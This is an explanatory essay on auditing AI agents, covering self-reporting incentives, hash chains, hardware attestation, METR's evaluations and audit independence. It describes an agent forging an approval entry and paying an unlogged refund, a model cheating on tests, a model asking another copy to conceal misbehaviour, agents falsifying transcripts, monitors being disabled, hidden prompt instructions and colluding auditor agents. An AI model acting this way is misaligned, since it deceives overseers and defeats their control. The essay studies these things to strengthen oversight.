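An authority can also reduce the penalty for violators who confess. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a violator will confess only if the reduced penalty is no more than *cF*, the chance of detection times the full penalty. With a 3% chance of detection and a $1,000 penalty, the reduced penalty can be at most $30. At exactly $30, breaking the rule is no more attractive than before, and the authority saves the cost of examining everyone who confesses. If its examinations miss half of the violations, the reduced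 penalty can be at most $15. A retailer offered half off for confessing would pay $500, compared with an average of $30 or less for staying silent. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often too small for this reason. They add that some people may fail to report because they underestimate the risk, because they know that detection is unlikely in their case, or because they don't know they have broken a rule.

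The retailer fits this theory fairly well. It has money to lose, it expects another audit next month, and it can respond by hiring more managers or having the processor block unapproved refunds. The agent pays no fines, but a penalty can still shape its behaviour during training, even if it fears nothing. If a grader checks some of its reports and deducts enough reward for the false ones, training will favour honest reports. OpenAI's confession training, described earlier, is more lenient than the scheme in the 1994 paper because it rewards an admission instead of charging a reduced penalty.

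After deployment, a fine changes how the agent behaves only if someone retrains it or changes its instructions. The retailer could tell the agent in its prompt that an auditor checks 3% of refunds, but the agent's response would depend on its training, and we have little reason to expect it to weigh the chance of being caught as a firm would.

Discounts for the firm could even make the agent's reports worse. Angelucci and Han note that schemes that reduce a company's penalty when it reports its own crimes often protect the employees involved as well. The retailer's agent would need similar protection. The retailer might get its discount by passing on the agent's report of 17 unapproved refunds. But if the developer then marks that report down in training, the next version of the agent may learn to leave such refunds out.

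## What does an attestation establish?

In the safer way to draw a sample, the retailer first gave the auditor a hash of each record, so that nobody could alter the records later without detection. The hashes protect against only that kind of cheating. An *attestation*, which is a signed statement that a particular fact is true, goes further. A processor can sign one about the program it is running, and an operations manager can sign one about last month's approvals. Before relying on either, an overseer needs to know exactly which fact the signature supports and who could still have deceived her.

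### Hashes, chains, signatures and checkpoints

Suppose the harness's log contains three entries:

1. Refund 31205, $610, approved by M. Chen, 13:41
2. Refund 31206, $1,150, approved by J. Ortiz, 13:47
3. Refund 31207, $840, approved by J. Ortiz, 14:02

Entry 3 is the false entry from the opening section. Ortiz had rejected that refund, and the agent filled in the approval itself. At 13:55 the agent also paid a $700 refund that nobody had approved, and the harness never logged it.

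A hash, the short fingerprint from the opening section, has the same length however long the text is: 256 bits for SHA-256, a common hash function. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, so an auditor who noted the hash of entry 1 in March can detect in April that someone changed $610 to $1,610. If the only copy of the hash sits beside the entry in the retailer's files, whoever edits the entry can replace the hash too. (A hash also conceals a short entry poorly, because a reader can try every likely approver and amount until one matches. Adding a long random string before hashing prevents this.)

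With *H* for the hash function, *e* for an entry and ‖ for joining two texts, the hash chain for these entries is:

$$h_1=H(e_1),\qquad h_2=H(h_1\,\|\,e_2),\qquad h_3=H(h_2\,\|\,e_3)$$

Someone with the whole file can change entry 1 and recompute all three hashes in a moment.

A digital signature makes that harder. The harness signs each hash with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. The signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. This protects well against a clerk who can edit the log but doesn't have the key. It doesn't protect against the retailer, which controls the harness and can sign a rewritten log.

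To guard against the retailer, an outside party has to keep a *checkpoint*, a dated copy of the latest hash. Because *h*₃ depends on every earlier entry, the outside party can use this one short string to detect any later change to the log up to 14:02.

| Change | Hash beside each entry | Hash chain | Signed chain | Signed chain with outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk edits entry 1 and nothing else | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
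| A clerk deletes entry 2 and its hash | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| A clerk deletes entry 3, the last one | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed |
| A clerk edits entry 1 and recomputes every hash | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed |
| The retailer does the same and signs again | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed |
| Entry 3 was false when the harness wrote it | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
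| The harness never entered the $700 refund | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

The third row is easy to overlook because a chain cut short at the end is still valid. The auditor therefore needs to know where the chain should stop. She can learn this from the checkpoint, provided the outside party received it after entry 3. If the retailer sends a checkpoint only at midnight, it has ten hours to rewrite the afternoon's entries.

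In the last two rows, the log did not change after the harness wrote it, so these methods have nothing to detect. The falsified records described earlier also did not change after they were written, and their chains all verified.

### How certificate transparency deals with omissions

The best-known system of outside checkpoints is certificate transparency, which protects web browsing. A certificate is an issuer's statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website, and issuers have sometimes given certificates to the wrong people. Under certificate transparency, issuers submit certificates to public logs, where a website's owner can look for any that someone else obtained for the site.

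These logs arrange their hashes in a tree. The log hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies only the hashes needed to recompute the path from that entry to the root. For the retailer's 40,000 refunds, that is 16 hashes, or 512 bytes, and the auditor can check one refund without seeing other customers' details. A second type of proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing any of it. Outsiders also compare the roots they receive, because an operator could otherwise show different logs to different people.

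None of this would reveal a certificate that an issuer kept out of the logs. But Chrome and Safari reject a public website's certificate unless it comes with signed promises from logs to include it, so an impostor gets little use from an unlogged one. The retailer could similarly have its payment processor refuse any refund without proof that the refund is in an independently witnessed log. The agent could then have paid the $700 only by logging it first or by finding another way to pay.

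### What a protected processor can sign

Checkpoints protect a log after the harness has written it. Hardware attestation concerns the program that does the writing, and it works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor and publishes what others need to verify its signatures.
2. The processor loads a program into a protected area of memory, often called an enclave, which the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter.
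3. It computes a hash of the program and its settings, known as the measurement.
4. The program creates a signing key inside the enclave. The processor then signs a report containing the measurement, the public half of that key and a random number chosen by the auditor, which stops anyone from reusing an old report.
5. The auditor checks the processor's signature and compares the measurement with that of the program she expected.

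If the comparison succeeds and the program keeps its key secret, any record signed with that key came from that program. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by the tampering it can expose. An agent's own account gets 0, because it exposes none. Logs kept by the provider get 1, because the agent cannot alter them but the provider can. Signed logs with an outside witness get 2, because they expose changes that the operator or provider makes after committing to the log. Only records produced in attested hardware, or with a comparable proof, get 3, because at the lower grades a provider could invent an entry before committing to it. An audit gets the grade of the weakest record it relies on.

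Even grade 3 does not show that the program works properly. If SWE-agent had run in an enclave, the processor would have signed an accurate measurement of a program that discards refused calls. If the source code is public, a reviewer can find the fault and use the measurement to confirm that it applies to this log. Nothing in the attestation shows that the program's input is true. If a message reading "approved, J. Ortiz" reaches the enclave, the signed record shows that it arrived, but Ortiz may not have approved anything. Ghanem and Al-Bander also concede that no grade holds if the enclave or the manufacturer's keys are compromised, which is a greater worry when the retailer keeps the machine in its own building.

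Researchers have begun to use this hardware for safety benchmarks. The enclave can load the model and the test questions, run the test, and sign the score with hashes of both. An outsider can then verify that the model got that score without seeing the model or showing the developer her questions. Ghanem and Al-Bander give such tests the top grade for a single run. The result applies to the agent a customer uses next month only if that agent also runs on attested hardware with the same measurement. Their paper proposes a design that would extend the guarantee to every tool call of a deployed agent, but it supports the design with analysis and a mathematical model, not a working agent.

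Verifiable inference aims to establish a narrower fact, that a stated model produced a stated output from a stated input. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept it as grade 3 evidence only "as it matures". Checking such records takes the auditor modest effort, which grows in proportion to their number, so a program could verify the records of 2,000 refunds in seconds. The operator bears most of the expense because it has to move its agent and its logging onto suitable hardware. The resulting evidence shows which program and model ran, but disputes are more often about what a manager did.

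### Signed records of part of the whole

A record can be authentic and unaltered but still misleading because it is incomplete. Suppose the auditor requests the March approvals, and the retailer's export tool stops at 1,500 rows and produces a file with a valid signature. When she matches the file against the processor's list of 2,000 large refunds, she finds 500 with no approval and might report them all as exceptions. If the processor's list is the one cut off at 1,500 instead, she finds an approval for every payment on it and never learns that there were others.

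The remedy is the statement of coverage and exclusions mentioned in the discussion of sampling. Ghanem and Al-Bander call this statement a record's *declared scope*. They keep it separate from the evidence grade because someone can tamper with a complete record, and a processor can correctly sign an incomplete one. If the scope is missing, they allow conclusions only about the part observed, whatever the record's grade.

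A check can also look at too little of each item. The company with the truncated readings, discussed earlier, found 298 web pages whose hash had changed between readings, and 294 of those had the same length as before. Someone comparing only lengths would have missed nearly 99% of the changes.

A declared scope is only as reliable as whoever declares it. Software can and should record automatically that it hit a limit, but the reasons for leaving things out usually come from a person.

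### What OpenAI told METR

A processor cannot sign a statement about why a company trained a model in a certain way or whether its staff know of contrary evidence, so outsiders have to ask the company. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, regularly does this. In August 2025, it introduced an "assurance checklist" for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading. The public saw little of the checklist. Sato, who works at METR, wrote that the published report omitted some of the checklist's details and specific language, but that no redaction affected the report's conclusions or tone.

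METR published more in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, and that further development on the existing trend would remain low-risk for six months. The risks it considered were AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold and AI agents surviving independently of people. METR listed the assumptions behind these conclusions and summarised what OpenAI had said about each. It stated that it had assumed OpenAI's answers were true and had not independently verified them.

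| OpenAI's answer, as METR summarised it | What METR used it for | METR's own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant capabilities suppressed, and no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning | The model had not deliberately done badly on the tests | 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, in which METR found no sign of this |
| No known evidence contradicting METR's results, and all techniques that drastically improve performance shared | The tests had not badly underestimated the model | Two other ways of running the model, which seemed to do worse |
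| No reliance on the model for critical safety work, and some human oversight of security-critical work | The model had no easy way to sabotage the evidence | The model's poor reliability on long tasks |
| Confidential information about METR's forecasting assumptions | A ceiling of 20 hours on the forecast | A calculation that gave 13 hours 25 minutes |

The last row refers to METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. METR measured 2 hours 42 minutes for this model and projected how high the figure could go by April 2026.

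In the first row, METR's evidence depends on OpenAI's answer. If OpenAI had trained the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, METR would probably have found nothing incriminating in the transcripts whether or not the model was holding back. The answer and the transcripts are therefore not two separate reasons for confidence. The forecast is better supported, because METR could calculate its own figure before adding a margin.

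The timetable was short. METR sent its questions on 5 November and received answers to the most critical ones five days later. It learned on 11 November which version of the model was final, and on 12 November that a bug might have distorted that version's results, so it gathered most of its published results after that. An enclave could have confirmed which version was tested, but not how OpenAI had trained it.

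### When the tests stop working

When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had less evidence of its own to compare with OpenAI's. The model cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

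METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of existing models, and that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based the first judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had also given updated answers to a questionnaire that METR developed for a wider study of AI companies. The evaluation's summary does not tie particular conclusions to particular answers, so a reader cannot work out which conclusions would be affected if an answer were wrong.

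OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Like an agent's unwelcome reports, these admissions deserve more belief than the reassuring answers. METR also treated them as a sign that OpenAI would detect worse behaviour. That inference is weaker. METR acknowledged that a later model with fewer reported incidents might simply have learned to avoid detection, and said that nobody could rule this out without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

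METR got some of that access for the wider study, its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the study used company statements. For example, the companies said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR considered this alongside information about the models' architecture, their performance on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and experiments on how misleading the reasoning could be.

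According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member also tested Anthropic's safeguards from the inside, spending three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring of its agents and finding several new vulnerabilities. The staff member disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, but METR thought the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the attacker's notes. Anthropic could truthfully have said "we monitor our agents" throughout, but METR could not have learned any of this from that statement.

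The study found that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small unauthorised operation, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR says its broader access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. The limit applies to the models of February and March 2026. METR based it partly on the fact that the companies' best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The looped design of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is a good reason to ask OpenAI whether that is still true. METR lists a second assessment for August to October 2026.

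### The rule for financial auditors

Auditors of company accounts have long relied on answers from management, under rules set out in International Standard on Auditing 580. The auditor must obtain a letter in which managers confirm, among other things, that they have given her all the relevant information and that the accounts include every transaction. If they refuse to confirm these points, she must decline to give an opinion. But the letter alone is never enough evidence for any of the claims in it.

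In the required statement about transactions, managers confirm that the records are complete, which is also something a signed log cannot prove. Managers may know about a second set of books or an unrecorded payment that no document would lead the auditor to. Asking them to confirm in writing that no such books or payments exist gives them a chance to disclose them, and creates evidence against them if they lie. The auditor still has to trace payments into the books herself.

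By this standard, METR's use of the checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was sound where METR could compare the answers with tests, and weak where an answer was the main evidence. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Sometimes an attestation is the only evidence an investigator can get on a point, as when OpenAI attested that the transcripts it supplied after the Hugging Face attack were unredacted.

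### What makes a person's signature worth more

Suppose the retailer's operations manager signs a statement every month that managers approved all the large refunds. The statement's value as evidence depends on how often she would also sign it when it was false. She happens to hear about an unapproved refund in 40% of the months that have one. If she faces no penalty for signing falsely and signs anyway, her statement has a likelihood ratio of 1. If a penalty makes her refuse whenever she knows of an exception, she still signs in the other 60% of those months, and the ratio rises to only 1.67. If she must also compare the payments with the approvals before signing, and this reveals an exception in 90% of those months, she signs in only 10% of them and the ratio rises to 10.

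| | She signs whatever she knows | A penalty makes her refuse if she knows of an exception |
|---|---|---|
| She relies on what she happens to hear | 1 | 1.67 |
| She compares the records first | 1 | 10 |

Liability can make a signatory honest about what she knows, but she may still be mistaken, because sincere people are often wrong about their own work. METR's 2025 progress report describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools were making them faster. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines part of an Anthropic risk report, cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys. An overseer should therefore ask a signatory how she knows, and prefer a statement from a named person who was in a position to find out over one from "the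 company", which leaves the overseer with nobody to ask.

An attestation's wording needs as much care as its signature. In METR's summary of OpenAI's answers, "no direct training pressure" does not rule out indirect pressure, such as rewarding the model for results it could get only by hiding something. "No known evidence" covers only what the company has looked for, and "some human oversight" could mean one person glancing at a dashboard. OpenAI's full answers may have been more precise. Liability can make attestations less informative, because it gives the lawyers who review them good reason to add such qualifiers.

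A later check can find errors that neither honesty nor careful drafting would prevent. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with filters against helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not run on these contractors' chats until April 2026, and that Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. During those eleven months, an employee who had read the company's plans could have sincerely attested that its models had the filters. A sample of the traffic could have shown that some of it was unfiltered.

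The statement "a person approved every refund above $500" would be much more useful if the retailer's manager also described how she checked it. She could write that on 3 April she compared the processor's list of March payments with the approval records, that both exports finished, that she excluded store credit, and that she found an earlier approval for each of the 2,000 refunds that needed one. An auditor could then repeat the comparison and ask the manager about any difference in the results.

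## How independent must the checker be?

The retailer's operations manager can describe exactly how she compared March payments with approvals, and an auditor can repeat the comparison. But the manager works for the retailer, used exports that the retailer's staff prepared, and may have had an AI system do the matching. How much this matters depends on what the overseer is worried about. A colleague in another department can catch an honest mistake but offers little protection if the whole firm wants to hide unapproved refunds.

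Independent checkers also need access to be useful. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators of advanced AI often get limited access to the models, limited information and little time.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models.

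| Level | What the auditor sees | What she can detect | What she takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited (weeks to a few months) | Several versions of one system, queried from outside; its written reasoning; a few internal documents and written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Most of what the company tells her |
| 2, moderate (months) | Some of the system's internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use; past incidents; staff interviews | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas she examines | That those areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving her |
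| 3, high (years) | The full internals of every model; any process, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment, including major training runs the company did not disclose | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high (continuous) | Tamper-evident logs of all the infrastructure; the hardware; sites, at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the system's designers |

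At level 2 the auditor still uses the company's documents but bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she gathers herself. For example, she re-runs some of the company's internal tests and confirms that the model she examined is the one customers get. Only levels 3 and 4 aim to catch a company that lies. Brundage and colleagues concede that even at level 3, someone convinced the company would cheat at every opportunity would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high.

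In the refund case, an auditor at level 1 would run the agent on test orders and read the manager's statement. At level 2, she would repeat some of the matching and interview managers. She would need something like level 3 to find a second payment provider that the retailer had deliberately hidden from her.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 achievable. They expected level 2 by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 possibly during 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year above that. They recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A favourable opinion at either level therefore assumes that the company was honest. (Several co-authors work for METR,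 Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out assessments of this kind, so they have an interest in promoting audits. They are frank about what the lower levels miss.)

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like level 1. METR queried the final model and a "railfree" version, read the model's raw reasoning, and received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire.

### Control, technology and evidence

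Even with full access, an auditor may have reason to overlook a problem, or may use a tool with the same blind spots as the agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes, the last of which is the evidence grade described in the discussion of attestation.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What technology her AI tools share with the agent | Who could falsify the evidence undetected |
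|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review their own work | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent, and everyone below |
| 1 | The same management, through a second team | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different version of the model | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation, which the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, if it invents a record before committing to it |
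| 3 | An outside party, such as a regulator or insurer, which appoints and pays her and can enforce access | No AI component, and she gets her data by a separate route | Only someone who breaks the protected hardware |

An audit's overall grade is its lowest grade on any axis. The argument for this weakest-link rule is that someone who wants an undeserved favourable opinion needs only one weakness to exploit. An auditor controlled by the firm can be made to approve anything, a tool that shares the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent missed, and records can be altered to support any conclusion. An audit therefore gets 0 overall if the auditor runs the agent's own model on the agent's own account of its work, even if a regulator appointed her.

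Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule in a mathematical model of an agent that checks invoices. The model covers four faults that the agent has missed or concealed. A note from a supplier contains a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice names a different payee, an operator rewrites the log, or the auditing agent secretly coordinates with the audited one. For each fault, they calculated the chance that the audit finds and reports it. These are some of the results:

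| Audit | Grades (control, technology, evidence) | Overall | Hidden instruction | Rewritten log | Worst of the four faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 0% | 0% |
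| Internal team, different technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 90% | 45.8% |

The rule handles the regulator's auditor well. Her average grade is the joint highest in the table, but she cannot detect a rewritten log. Across all 64 combinations of grades, the average overstated an audit's worst-case detection 92% of the time, and the lowest grade did so 27% of the time. Multiplying the three grades overstated it less often (16%) but understated it more often (34%, against 23% for the lowest grade).

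The rule is worse at ranking audits. The internal team with different technology gets a lower overall grade than the outside firm in the last row but does better on the worst fault. The rule also treats a 1 for control and a 1 for evidence as equally serious weaknesses, which they are not. And it assumes an opponent who attacks the weakest point, but honest mistakes are not aimed at the auditor's blind spot. An overseer should therefore ask for all three grades and compare them with her specific worry. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every audit report to publish all three.

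### Where the 5.9% comes from

An internal audit with a second AI agent and the provider's logs is a realistic arrangement, so the 5.9% in the first row could easily circulate as a finding about such audits. It follows entirely from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose:

1. The audited agent misses 100 of every 1,000 faults.
2. An auditing agent built on the same model misses 90 of those 100 for the same reason.
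3. It catches nearly all of the other ten, which makes 9.9 of the 100.
4. The internal team reports 60% of what the auditing agent catches, and 0.6 × 9.9% is 5.9%.

Nobody has measured these values for a working audit. If the share in step 2 is between 80% and 95% and the share in step 4 is between 40% and 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also ignores false alarms and anything the human auditors might find themselves. The zero for a rewritten log does not depend on these values, because it follows from the assumption that nobody can detect the rewriting of an ordinary log.

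### Many AI reviewers, few opinions

A retailer whose reviewing agent shares the refund agent's blind spots gets a limited benefit from adding reviewers that tend to miss the same errors. The design-effect formula from the discussion of sampling applies here, with reviewers in place of refunds. If the misses of any two reviewers have correlation *ρ*, then *n* reviewers are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, nine to 1.8 and a hundred to 1.98. The total never exceeds 1/*ρ*, which is two in this case.

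Measured evidence suggests that a correlation of 0.5 is plausible. Kohli (2026), whose results Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, found that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text that models had written, so the figure may not carry over to audits, and Ghanem and Al-Bander did not re-examine how Kohli derived it. Still, it shows that using models from different vendors may not provide many independent opinions. People have the same problem to some degree, because some inputs are hard for everyone. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program, written separately to one specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance.

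"Worth two opinions" describes how reliable the reviewers' average verdict is. The retailer's auditor may care more about whether at least one reviewer notices an unapproved refund, and she cannot work that out from the correlation alone. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of faults, 1% of faults will get past both. For nine reviewers with the correlation implied by Kohli's result, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that 4.6% of faults would get past all nine if there are some faults that no reviewer can catch, but the figure could be as low as 0.9% if faults only vary in difficulty. Results from pairs of reviewers fit both possibilities, so finding out which is nearer the truth would require testing larger panels.

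A different kind of check is likely to help more than another AI reviewer. For the refunds, a short program that matches payments with approvals shares no model with the agent, and a persuasive note cannot change its result. But the program can still share other sources of error with the agent. If it reads approvals through the export tool that stops at 1,500 rows, it will miss any approvals past that limit, and if the person who configured the agent also wrote the program, both may treat store credit wrongly. The auditor should also ask vendors which model their reviewing tool uses. If a vendor won't say, Ghanem and Al-Bander allow a score of at most 1 for technology, because the tool may well run on the same model as the agent.

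### Who approves the text, and who pays

An evaluator may find a problem and be unable to publish it. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that this review covered only confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. OpenAI's formal rights were broader. As with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it could have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. The informal understanding seems to have held, but it would be hardest to keep if METR found something very damaging, when readers would most need it to hold.

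OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Evaluators must submit their work for written approval before publishing it. One extract treats the output of unreleased models as confidential, and another treats the contract's terms as confidential. Under a clause like the second, an evaluator might need permission to tell readers what restrictions she worked under.

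OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators, either directly or with credit for using its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary but insufficient, because an evaluator may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable report. Declining payment does not remove that concern. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but this funding gives it no right to examine unreleased models. This is why Ghanem and Al-Bander give their top grade for control only to auditors with enforceable access, and they add that such auditors barely exist.

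An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that METR never intended to claim that it had audited anything. According to METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four participating companies allowed more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. When METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Other evaluators could easily do the same, which would let readers see whether criticism softened between versions.

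### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI progress and pledged, as a first step, to place outside evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day to follow. He spoke of "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

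Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. No other organisation has this access. Evaluators in a middle tier have less access but can publish without permission, while those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

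OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it disclosed a pilot in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking its internal monitoring of agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) describes separate tasks for each. For example, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

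The most detailed terms concern Apollo Research, which studies whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. The terms come from Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
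| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices generally | Agreed claims about specific models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged legal advice, model architecture | Anything too difficult, too risky for security or too commercially sensitive to share, but nothing merely because it is unfavourable |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Only staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
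| Publication | No veto; redactions in categories fixed in advance, which METR can publicly criticise | Apollo's own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence; Apollo can explain its working conditions |

Apollo's terms do not amount to employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of evaluators but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that six companies signed in late September, rather than to the pledge. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase, so later phases may go further. In the meantime, Apollo's right to explain its limits is valuable because readers can at least discount its conclusions accordingly.

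Anthropic's terms are better, but they still exclude model architecture, which is a serious limitation. GPT-6 Astra's looped design showed that architecture can affect whether anyone can read a model's reasoning, which METR relies on in its assessments. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but that it says it will generally try to share architectural details when they really matter, after internal approval.

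Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas both AI companies entered these arrangements voluntarily. The arrangement also involves fewer people. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. They can establish that a problem exists, but if they find none, that would be weaker evidence that none exists.

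### The case for relying on insiders

Some people would rather improve checks by a company's own staff. Insiders know where the problems are, see events as they happen and already have access that outsiders must negotiate for. They may also have equipment that outsiders lack. OpenAI ran its own experiments to find out how dangerous its openly released gpt-oss models could become if someone retrained them for harm, and asked outsiders to review its methods, because few organisations could have repeated the work. The invoice model also gives this view some support, since an internal team with good technology and attested records did far better on the worst fault than an outside firm using the agent's own model family.

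But that result assumes an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, and the main objection to insiders is that their employer can discourage them from reporting. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too dependent to give credible assurance, and a dispute at OpenAI shows why.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the company suspected them of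 leaking model designs, and that its security officers found some had sent disappearing messages to an outside safety researcher. The three say they never received a written explanation. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

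Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Someone might use disappearing messages to leak information or to keep conversations private. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but OpenAI's November agreement with METR is evidence against that. Whichever account is right, anyone at OpenAI who considers telling an evaluator something awkward now has to weigh the chance of losing their job, and may say less even if the company never intended that.

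Insiders are therefore most useful when they can pass on what they know without their employer choosing who speaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers, and even rewards for them. For the retailer's auditor, interviewing staff is simpler. She should choose whom to interview from the full staff list, speak to them without their managers present, and then look for records of whatever they tell her. An employee in the refunds team, for example, may know that shop assistants sometimes issue refunds at the till when the agent asks them to, which no list from the payment processor would show.

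## What happened when investigators had to rely on partly false logs?

Three outsiders reconstructed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, largely from transcripts that some of the attacking OpenAI agents had partly falsified. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found and how much they trust it.

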